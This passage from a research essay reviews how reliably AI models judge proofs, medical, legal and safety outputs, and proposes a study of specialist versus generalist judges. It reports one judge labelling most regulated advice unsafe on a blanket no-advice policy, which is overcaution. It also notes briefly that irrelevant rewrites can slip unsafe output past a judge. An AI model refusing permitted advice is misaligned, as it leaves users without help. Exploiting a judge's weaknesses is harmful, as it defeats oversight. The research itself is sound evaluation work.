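Overall pass rates can hide both kinds of error. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues compared seven AI judges with 48 experts on more than 1,300 AI-written proofs of university-level problems. The experts passed 67.7 percent of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 came closest, passing 72.2 percent, but it passed 39.6 percent of the proofs that the experts had failed and failed 12.3 percent of those they had passed:

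0.677 × 87.7 + 0.323 × 39.6 = 72.2 percent

The strongest judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, accepted 38.0 percent of the flawed proofs, and Llama 4 Maverick accepted 74.8 percent. Many of the flawed proofs in analysis had a sound structure but one subtle, fatal gap, such as confusing two kinds of convergence.

Several judges were too generous in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct a new object. In complex analysis, some were harsher than the experts, who accepted proofs that left out standard steps. A judge's average severity across mathematics is therefore a poor guide to its severity in one branch.

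Some judges also give nearly correct work too much partial credit. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad and planted errors in them, such as using a lemma without justifying it. Experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7, and two experts' grades were within a point of each other 85 percent of the time. Even when given a correct solution and a marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro graded about 1.4 points too high on average and Kimi K2.5 about 2.2 points too high. DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded 0.6 points too low.

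*RefGrader* (2025) found a similar tendency to overrate weak and partly correct solutions. The same grader would have looked good if it had been tested only on whether each solution was fully correct.

### Whether a judge must be able to solve the problem

A weaker model could supervise a stronger one if checking a solution is easier than finding one. Tan and colleagues tested whether it is easier by having four models answer the JudgeBench questions themselves. Overall, each model was about as accurate at solving as at judging. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, solved 64.6 percent and judged 64.3 percent correctly.

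Results varied widely between subjects, which the totals don't show. GPT-4o judged 75.0 percent of the mathematics pairs correctly but solved only 58.9 percent of the questions. In coding, it judged 59.5 percent of the pairs correctly and solved 73.8 percent of the questions. This may be because a false step in mathematics is visible on the page, while a bug may appear only when the program runs. Being able to solve a problem is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for judging it, though the two abilities tend to go together.

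Kong and colleagues compared how well eleven models wrote and judged proofs for 31 doctoral-level problems. The models that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones (rank correlation 0.78). But they tended to accept fewer valid proofs (−0.49), and the correlation between proof writing and overall judging performance was only 0.21. With eleven models, only the 0.78 correlation is clearly different from zero. Better provers may notice more errors, or they may just be stricter. GPT-5.5, the best prover, accepted 53 percent of the valid proofs in this subset, whereas Claude Opus 4.8, the third best, accepted 96 percent.

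*Variation in Verification* (2025) also found that solving and judging abilities generally rise together. More worryingly, it found that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to detect. A judge that stays the same will therefore miss a growing share of errors as the models it supervises improve, even if they make fewer errors in total.

### What a reference answer changes

A judge that has a correct solution to compare with doesn't have to solve the problem itself. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a judge without a reference solution overscored weak proofs by an average of 1.7 points on a seven-point scale.

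The benefit was smaller in Ospanov and colleagues' experiment, which measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. The best AI judge reached 0.53 when it saw only the problem and the attempted solution, and no judge reached 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. The extra material raised agreement by only 0.06 on average. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, did worse with it because they often failed to follow the reference solution and made things up.

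This test of references was unusually difficult because the researchers had planted the errors in correct solutions. A faulty proof could look almost the same as the reference, and a judge who compared them carelessly would find little wrong.

Reference answers can also make a judge too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI judge compared answers to legal questions with the official ones and agreed with human raters 88.3 percent of the time. Calculations from the published totals show that it accepted about 3 percent of the answers the raters considered wrong but rejected 15 percent of those they considered right, often because a correct answer was less specific than the official one. The raters were two of the researchers, who had no legal training but could judge the answers because they also had the official ones.

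*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that scores from Google's automatic proof grader correlated highly with those of experts. However, the grader missed some high-level logical errors and marked down some correct solutions for being unconventional. The paper recommends using it alongside human graders when individual results matter.

Nobody has a reference solution for a new theorem. Ospanov and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their method for research papers, where an AI judge would save experts the most time.

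### Health and law

Experts in health and law often have to judge advice that has no reference answer to compare it with. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), Szymanski and colleagues compared an AI judge with specialists in dietetics and mental health. On accuracy, the AI agreed more with the mental health specialists than with the dietitians. Telling the model to act as an expert slightly improved agreement on some questions but reduced it on others, markedly so for clarity in mental health. This mixed result isn't surprising, since the instruction doesn't give the model an expert's knowledge or standards.

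More recent models agree more closely with physicians. On most tasks in Buckley and colleagues' study, the best general-purpose models agreed with physicians about as often as two physicians agreed with each other, but they fell clearly short on managing a patient's care. That gap matters because bad advice about treatment can harm a patient even when the diagnosis is right. The results are also averages over all answers, so they don't show how often a judge would approve fluent but dangerous advice.

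Legal experts can disagree about an answer even when they see the same fault in it. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that reached an acceptable conclusion without citing Section 1023/1, the provision that decided the case. One examiner gave it minimal credit because of the omission, while the other considered the provision implicit and accepted the reasoning. Three AI judges identified the missing citation but still placed the answer in the category for a correct conclusion with acceptable reasoning. Their grading matched the lenient examiner's, so it was an error only if the strict examiner was right.

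A single answer can't show how common this is. Agreement among the three law students who rated analyses of human rights cases was also very low after correcting for chance, partly because most of the analyses were good. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) found that AI grading differed substantially from human grading on a Polish legal qualification exam, where fluent answers could hide serious errors of reasoning. It tested models such as GPT-4.1, and newer judges may do better. Studies like this also need at least two human graders per answer, to check whether the AI differs from a human grader more than two examiners usually differ from each other.

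### Agreement about safety

Standards vary even more in safety evaluation. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues had six AI judges answer six yes-or-no questions about each of GPT-4o-mini's responses to two groups of requests. The first group had 300 requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. The second had 56 requests involving more obvious harms, such as violence, self-harm and crime. The table gives the judges' agreement in English, with Krippendorff's alpha in brackets.

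| Criterion | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and other obvious harms |
|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | 74% (−0.04) | 92% (0.60) |
| Is it helpful? | 90% (0.19) | 90% (0.78) |
| Does it refuse? | 99.8% (0.40) | 95% (0.90) |
| Does it give warnings? | 82% (0.13) | 81% (0.52) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 77% (0.54) | 77% (0.52) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85% (0.19) | 54% (0.03) |

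The judges agreed about helpfulness 90 percent of the time in both groups, but alpha was 0.19 in one and 0.78 in the other. Rearranging the formula for alpha shows why:

agreement expected by chance = 1 − (1 − observed agreement) / (1 − alpha)

For regulated advice, chance agreement was about 88 percent. The judges called nearly every response helpful, so they would have agreed almost as often if each had given the same number of yeses at random. For the obvious harms, where the answers were more mixed, chance agreement was only about 55 percent. Chance agreement is also high in a safety audit if nearly every response is safe, so two judges can agree 98 percent of the time without agreeing on a single violation.

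One judge may have caused most of the disagreement behind the alpha of −0.04 for the safety of regulated advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these responses unsafe, explaining that an AI shouldn't give such advice at all. Five of the 15 pairs of judges include Haiku. If the other five judges had always agreed, Haiku would have had to disagree with them 79 percent of the time to bring overall agreement down to 74 percent. That is plausible given how many responses it called unsafe. Haiku was applying a stricter policy, and the study has no correct labels against which to check that policy.

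Some of the inconsistency is harder to defend. Gemini 2.5 Flash called one response safe in English but its Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked warnings, though the English version lacked them too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues noticed more generally that this judge was better at recognising what a response contained than what it left out.

The test of rewritten responses, in which verdicts were expected to stay the same, is less convincing because some versions made an endorsement more enthusiastic and others made it more cautious. Enthusiastic advice about a loan may be less safe than cautious advice, so a different verdict may be correct. Other research has found that changes unrelated to safety can also alter a judge's verdict, which someone could exploit to get unsafe output past the judge.

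### Missing knowledge, surface cues and unclear standards

Missing knowledge explains fewer of these judging errors than one might expect, at least in olympiad mathematics. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), Naik, Shabadi and colleagues searched for prompts that would help GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in 140 faulty proofs. At least one of twelve prompts led the model to the right error in all but a handful of the proofs. With the strictest single prompt, it found the error in 108. So the model must have been able to recognise most of the errors it missed under an ordinary prompt.

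Twelve attempts give a judge more chances to reach the right verdict, and the researchers developed the prompts on these same proofs. The strict prompts also rejected up to 37 percent of correct proofs. A better test is whether combining prompts improves verdicts on other proofs. Naik and colleagues ran twelve checks on each proof and accepted it if at least eight were favourable. On a separate dataset, this raised the average of Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on incorrect ones from 75.5 to 85.2 percent, without adding any knowledge to the model.

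Sometimes a judge's knowledge makes its verdict worse. Naik and colleagues describe a judge that reached a gap in a proof, filled it in itself and then passed the proof. A weaker mathematician might have stopped there. One of their more successful prompts uses this tendency by asking the judge to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair was substantial.

Knowledge probably matters more in advanced mathematics, where the best model in Kong and colleagues' study could prove only about half of the doctoral-level problems. Even there, much of the difference between judges came from how strict they were.

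The evidence that surface cues mislead judges is weaker. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, 16 of the 20 largest disagreements involved proofs with a sophisticated presentation and a fundamental error. But AI-written proofs are usually polished, so a fair test would also measure how common polish was among the proofs that caused no disagreement. Gonzalez and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick favoured proofs with more mathematical typesetting. The correlations were 0.17 and 0.16, which would account for about 3 percent of the variation, and GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such preference. Surface cues are a problem for some judges, but they can't explain why the best judges pass more than a third of flawed proofs.

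Unclear standards matter most in law and safety, where judges can notice the same omission but disagree about whether it is serious. They matter less in mathematics when graders have precise instructions. Dekoninck and colleagues reviewed the disagreements between their experts and found that most arose because one expert had overlooked an error.

Proofs that spell out every step leave less room for argument about what an author may omit. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) used proofs of this kind and found that DeepSeek-Reasoner accepted 28 of 53 faulty ones, while Gemini 3.1 accepted none. Gemini 3.1 Pro had accepted half of the invalid proofs in Kong and colleagues' study, but the mathematics there was more advanced, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Giving the same judge those invalid proofs both as written and with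 every step spelled out would show how much of the difference comes from omitted steps.

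## How to test whether breadth costs discrimination

The closest existing test comes from medicine. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) started with correct logs of work on patient records, most of them produced by AI agents, and made copies with one error planted in each, such as a skipped laboratory test or a dose ten times too high. Six AI judges assessed 416 faulty logs and the 193 correct ones. They included Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model, and MedGemma 27B, its medical counterpart of the same size. MedGemma did worse than Gemma, and it was the only judge of the six to miss dangerous overdoses.

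This result is a reason to doubt that medical training makes a better judge of medical work, but it doesn't show whether breadth reduces discrimination. Many of the planted errors call for careful reading more than medical knowledge, and the test had no items from outside medicine. It also compared only one specialist with one generalist, which may differ for reasons unrelated to breadth. A better design would keep the planted errors and add more judges, a second field and an independent measure of difficulty.

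### Judges that differ only in breadth

Researchers could start with ten general-purpose models of about 30 billion parameters and train three versions of each. One version learns from 10,000 judgments of medical answers, another from 10,000 judgments of mathematical proofs, and the third from 10,000 judgments spread evenly over twenty fields. This gives ten medical specialists, ten mathematics specialists and ten generalists.

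All three versions start from the same point and get the same amount of training, so they differ mainly in how broad that training is. Comparing a trained specialist with an untrained generalist would mix the effect of specialising with the effect of learning to judge. With two kinds of specialist, each one's field also serves as the outside field for the other.

The ten starting models should come from as many developers as possible. Anand (2026) found in *Ask Which, Not How Good* that judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family, so a test with ten copies of one model would underestimate how much judges vary.

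Every judge has to score every item. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) propose scoring ordinary models with fewer judgments by having judges take turns, so that their differences in severity cancel. With five judges and five calls per question, this cut the variance of a model's benchmark score by 30 to 35 percent compared with picking a judge at random each time. Taking turns would not work here, because no two judges would score the same response. But they also found that a fixed budget is better spent on new questions than on several answers to the same question, so each pair of responses should come from a different question.

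### Pairs sorted by difficulty

The test uses 1,800 pairs of responses, half medical and half mathematical. One response in each pair is better. In half of the pairs, the worse response is a copy of the better one with a single planted error. The other pairs contain errors that people or models really made.

For the real errors, three experts with plenty of time decide which response is better. Five other people from the field then spend five minutes each on every pair, and the share who choose correctly determines whether the pair counts as easy, medium or hard. Each field needs 300 pairs at each level. If the experts take half an hour per pair, the two groups would need about 2,100 hours, which would probably cost far more than the AI verdicts.

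Choosing the hard pairs from those the generalist AI judges get wrong would save that money, but it would make those judges look worse than they are, because some of their mistakes are bad luck. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested 12 models as reviewers of computer chip designs and built a hard set from the pairs that at least six of them got wrong. Mahmud recommends the set for testing future models, not as an unbiased test of those 12.

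The severity of a planted fault should be recorded separately from how hard it is to spot. A tenfold overdose could kill a patient but may be easier to spot than a slightly wrong dosing interval that does no harm. Ghafouri graded errors by potential harm, using rules that no clinician had reviewed, and only 12 errors were in the worst category.

### Both orders, repeats and harmless changes

Each judge sees every pair in both orders and must choose one response. In Anand's tests, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and for one system the difference was 25 points. Researchers should average the results from the two orders and report the position flip rate separately. If they counted only pairs that a judge got right both times, a judge with a strong position bias would appear to discriminate poorly.

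Each judge sees a fifth of the pairs three times in each order, as hidden repeats. The researchers need to check that each repeat produces a new verdict. When Anand first ran repeats, 99.8 percent of the verdicts were stored copies, which Anand detected from the response identifiers.

All judges should write their reasoning before their verdict. Mahmud found 15 responses in which a model gave its verdict first and then argued for the opposite one. Putting the explanation first raised the accuracy of three models by 8 points on average.

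Some extra pairs should differ only in layout, wording or length. Neither response in these pairs is better, so a consistent preference for the longer one, for example, is a bias. Researchers can make these pairs, and duplicate items for the repeats, with the Judge Reliability Harness, free software that Dev and colleagues published through RAND, a US research organisation, in February 2026.

The harness's standard rule-breaking rewrite is meant to be a clear violation, so most of those pairs would be easy to judge. The harness also lets a person accept, edit or reject each rewrite, and this step matters. When Dev and colleagues planted violations in 16 logs of AI agents at work, a reviewer had to edit 14 of them.

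Comparing pairs removes the effect of differences in judges' severity, but a judge used for oversight often sees only one response. Most of Mahmud's reviewers were better at picking the correct design out of two than at classifying each separately. In a second round, judges should therefore see each response by itself, and *d′* should be calculated as for the pathologists.

### The trade-off as an interaction

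If breadth costs discrimination, the gap between specialists and generalists should widen as the pairs get harder. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one thing (the type of judge) depends on another (the difficulty):

trade-off = (specialists − generalists on hard pairs) − (specialists − generalists on easy pairs)

The percentages in this table are invented.

| Pairs and judges | Easy | Medium | Hard |
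|---|---|---|---|
| Medical pairs, medical specialists | 96% | 88% | 74% |
| Medical pairs, generalists | 95% | 80% | 62% |
| Mathematical pairs, medical specialists | 94% | 78% | 60% |
| Mathematical pairs, generalists | 95% | 80% | 62% |

On medical pairs, the trade-off is (74 − 62) − (96 − 95) = 11 points. On mathematical pairs, it is (60 − 62) − (94 − 95) = −1 point. The medical specialists are therefore better at hard cases in their own field, but not in general. If the trade-off had been 11 points in both fields, the likelier explanation would be that narrow training had made them better judges in general.

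The gap should widen as pairs get harder, then shrink as they become nearly impossible. For the two judges in the score model, with slopes of 1 and 2, the gap peaks at about 16 points when the items are two units apart. It falls to less than 4 points at a quarter of a unit, where both judges are nearly guessing. The specialist pathologists' advantage was also smaller in the class that most of them got wrong. A study whose hardest pairs are nearly impossible could miss a real trade-off, so the design includes a middle level of difficulty.

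Item response theory can estimate discrimination more directly, using the pairs at every level. For two responses with qualities θ₁ and θ₂, the model becomes:

P(judge picks the first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ₁ − θ₂) − *b*))

Here α is the judge's discrimination and *b* is its preference for the first position. Choi and colleagues fitted their model to one judge at a time, but in this study researchers would fit all thirty judges together, with a separate α for each judge in each field. The qualities should come from the experts. If they came from the AI verdicts, a pair that most judges got wrong would enter the model with its qualities reversed.

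Choi and colleagues point out that on a five-point scale, one judge may use every score and another only the top three, which makes their values of α hard to compare. Having judges choose between two responses also avoids this problem.

### How many judges and pairs

How precise the 11-point estimate is depends on where the variation comes from. If each verdict counts as 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, then:

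verdict = average + pair + judge + judge-by-pair + repeat error

This table gives invented variances for the generalists on hard medical pairs.

| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | 0.100 | Some pairs are harder for every judge |
| Judge | 0.002 | Some judges are better on average |
| Judge-by-pair | 0.080 | Judges succeed on different pairs |
| Repeat error | 0.054 | A judge changes its verdict on the same pair |

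The total is 0.236, which is the variance of any result that is right 62 percent of the time (0.62 × 0.38). A repeat error of 0.054 means two runs of the same judge disagree on about 11 percent of pairs. Without repeated runs, the last two rows could not be separated. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) has this limitation because it collected only one rating per combination of conditions.

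Specialists and generalists judge the same pairs, so the variance between pairs cancels when researchers subtract one group's accuracy from the other's. But specialists will have a bigger advantage on some pairs than on others. Suppose this advantage varies with a standard deviation of 20 points, a variance of 0.04. With *J* judges of each type and *n* pairs, each shown in two orders, the variance of the gap is:

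2 × 0.002 / *J* + 0.04 / *n* + 2 × 0.080 / (*J* × *n*) + 2 × 0.054 / (2 × *J* × *n*)

For ten judges and 300 pairs, the variance is 0.00040 + 0.00013 + 0.00005 + 0.00002 = 0.00060, so the gap has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The trade-off is the difference between two gaps, so we double the variance, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points. This estimate is cautious because verdicts on easy pairs vary less. The table shows the same calculation for other study sizes.

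| Judges of each type | Standard error with 300 pairs per level | With 3,000 pairs per level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 points | 9.0 points |
| 3 | 5.8 points | 5.2 points |
| 10 | 3.5 points | 2.9 points |

With ten judges of each type, a study has about an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect three times its standard error, so 300 pairs per level would be enough to detect a trade-off of about 10 points. The comparison between fields is less certain because the 12-point difference between medicine and mathematics would have a standard error of about 5 points, but the mathematics specialists provide a second estimate with the fields reversed.

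The study needs about 150,000 verdicts, including the repeats but not the extra pairs or the second round. That is less than half the 350,000 that Anand collected.

With only one judge of each type, ten times as many pairs would hardly help, because adding pairs doesn't change the difference between those two particular judges. Anand found a similar limit when scoring systems on MT-Bench with a general 0–5 rubric. A single current judge could not reach a reliability of 0.8 with any number of questions, but five judges could with 30 questions.

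This matters only for conclusions about specialists in general. A hospital choosing between MedGemma and Gemma needs to know which of the two is better, and doesn't need the other judges. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) calls the models "fixed" in the hospital's case and "random" when they represent a wider group.

Extra repeats also add little reliability for their cost. In Kishore's simulated data, five runs of one model with one prompt raised reliability from 0.74 to 0.78, while four calls split across two models and two prompts raised it to 0.88. The study should therefore use several wordings of the instructions, and give every judge the same wording for the same pair.

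### Statistics that could mislead

Zhu also tested two other statistics that, like KR-20, can reflect the material more than the judge. Both are easy to mistake for measures of accuracy. The dependability index compares how far scores lie from the pass mark with how much error they contain. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates whether a pass or fail would match the result on a much larger set of checklist points.

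At a pass mark of five points out of ten, Claude Haiku 4.5 made the right pass-or-fail decision 92.8 percent of the time. Its dependability index was 0.60 and its Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.81. Error-free marks would have produced lower values on both, 0.54 and 0.78. Zhu's remedy is to calculate every such statistic on the correct labels too, which shows how much of the value comes from the material.

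Zhu also criticises Choi and colleagues for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. The criticism is fair, because all seven of their judges had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 when rating whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, but between 0.83 and 0.93 when rating the relevance of summaries. The material or the scale probably caused the low scores. Choi and colleagues' check for sensitivity to typos and synonyms is still an easy way to find unstable instructions before the main study. Researchers should not use it to drop judges, because that could remove more of one type than the other.

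Missing verdicts can also distort the comparison. In Zhu's study, 30 of 210 outputs were unreadable, and counting them as errors would have lowered accuracy from 92.8 to 79.5 percent. If specialists produce more unreadable output than generalists, excluding it would overstate their relative accuracy.

Asking for several scores at once creates another problem, because the scores may overlap and may not explain the overall verdict. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges compare answers from Arena-Hard on five criteria, such as correctness and style, and then give an overall verdict. Scores on the criteria failed to explain 26 percent of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts, and about 90 percent for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off. Most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93. Good answers are often good in several ways,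 so the correlations alone don't prove that the judges confused the criteria. But if a judge's overall verdicts are only weakly related to its correctness scores, researchers can't tell which differences between answers it is discriminating on.

The judges in this study should therefore answer a single question, such as which response contains the more serious error. The analysis should also use the individual verdicts, because Feuer and colleagues found that converting verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, hid disagreement and made the results look almost perfectly stable.

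### When experts disagree about the answer

The most serious objection is that the hard pairs are the ones where experts are most likely to be wrong or divided. If a share of the labels is wrong, and these mistakes have nothing to do with the judges' own, then:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − 2 × share of wrong labels)

The hypothetical 12-point gap shrinks to 9.6 points if 10 percent of the labels on hard pairs are wrong, and to 7.2 points if 20 percent are. Easy pairs have few wrong labels, so their results would change little, and the trade-off would look smaller than it is.

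Wrong labels can also make the trade-off look larger than it is if the specialists share the habits of the experts who set the labels, as the dermatopathologists may have done. These experts should therefore come from different institutions than the people who wrote the specialists' training examples.

Leaving out the disputed pairs would remove many of the hard cases. It would be better to keep them and report results separately for pairs with unanimous and split expert verdicts. Expert agreement should also be reported separately for each field and level. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve people and six AI judges scored 150 items from six benchmarks. Both groups looked highly reliable on the combined items, but agreement among the AI judges dropped sharply on open-ended tasks.

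Researchers can run a partial check in mathematics by choosing proofs that also have a version in a formal language that software can verify. If a trade-off appeared in medicine but not in mathematics, the medical specialists might just be agreeing with the medical experts.

Somebody should also read the pairs that nearly every judge gets wrong. Mahmud did something similar and found six faulty labels among 120 pairs. Those six labels accounted for half of the bugs that the reviewers had supposedly missed. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a software setting cut off some of the generated responses and produced a false effect. A larger sample and a replication made the effect more convincing. The researchers discovered the fault by reading the responses.

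### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Planted faults are useful because researchers know exactly what is wrong, but they may be easier to find than real ones. Mahmud compared the two on the same 42 chip designs. The 12 reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6 percent) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8 percent). Most of the real bugs came from AI-written code, and each planted one changed a single operation.

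*Beyond Imitation* (2026) similarly found that AI systems reviewing research papers did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a language model had inserted. People who read 50 of the inserted contradictions judged that 34 percent did not fit the surrounding sentences, but that only 8 percent sounded obviously AI-written.

Natural-looking faults would not be enough. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people took 164 of 196 faulty AI-written programs for students' work and rated the AI's errors as more plausible than real students' errors. But most of the AI's errors were of two simple kinds, while the students also chose the wrong method or made several mistakes at once.

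Planted faults bias the comparison if a generalist can find them without knowing the field, for example because one sentence no longer fits the next. Specialists would then have less chance to use their knowledge, and the study would underestimate the trade-off. It could overestimate the trade-off if the faults resembled the errors in the specialists' training examples. A fault that is easier for everyone does not by itself bias the comparison, since specialists and generalists see the same pairs.

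For this reason, half of the pairs contain real errors, and researchers should calculate the trade-off separately for each half. Some questions should have two pairs instead of the usual one, with a real error in one pair and a planted error in the other, as in Mahmud's comparison. If specialists do better than generalists on the real errors but not on the planted ones, the planted errors are probably recognizable as planted.
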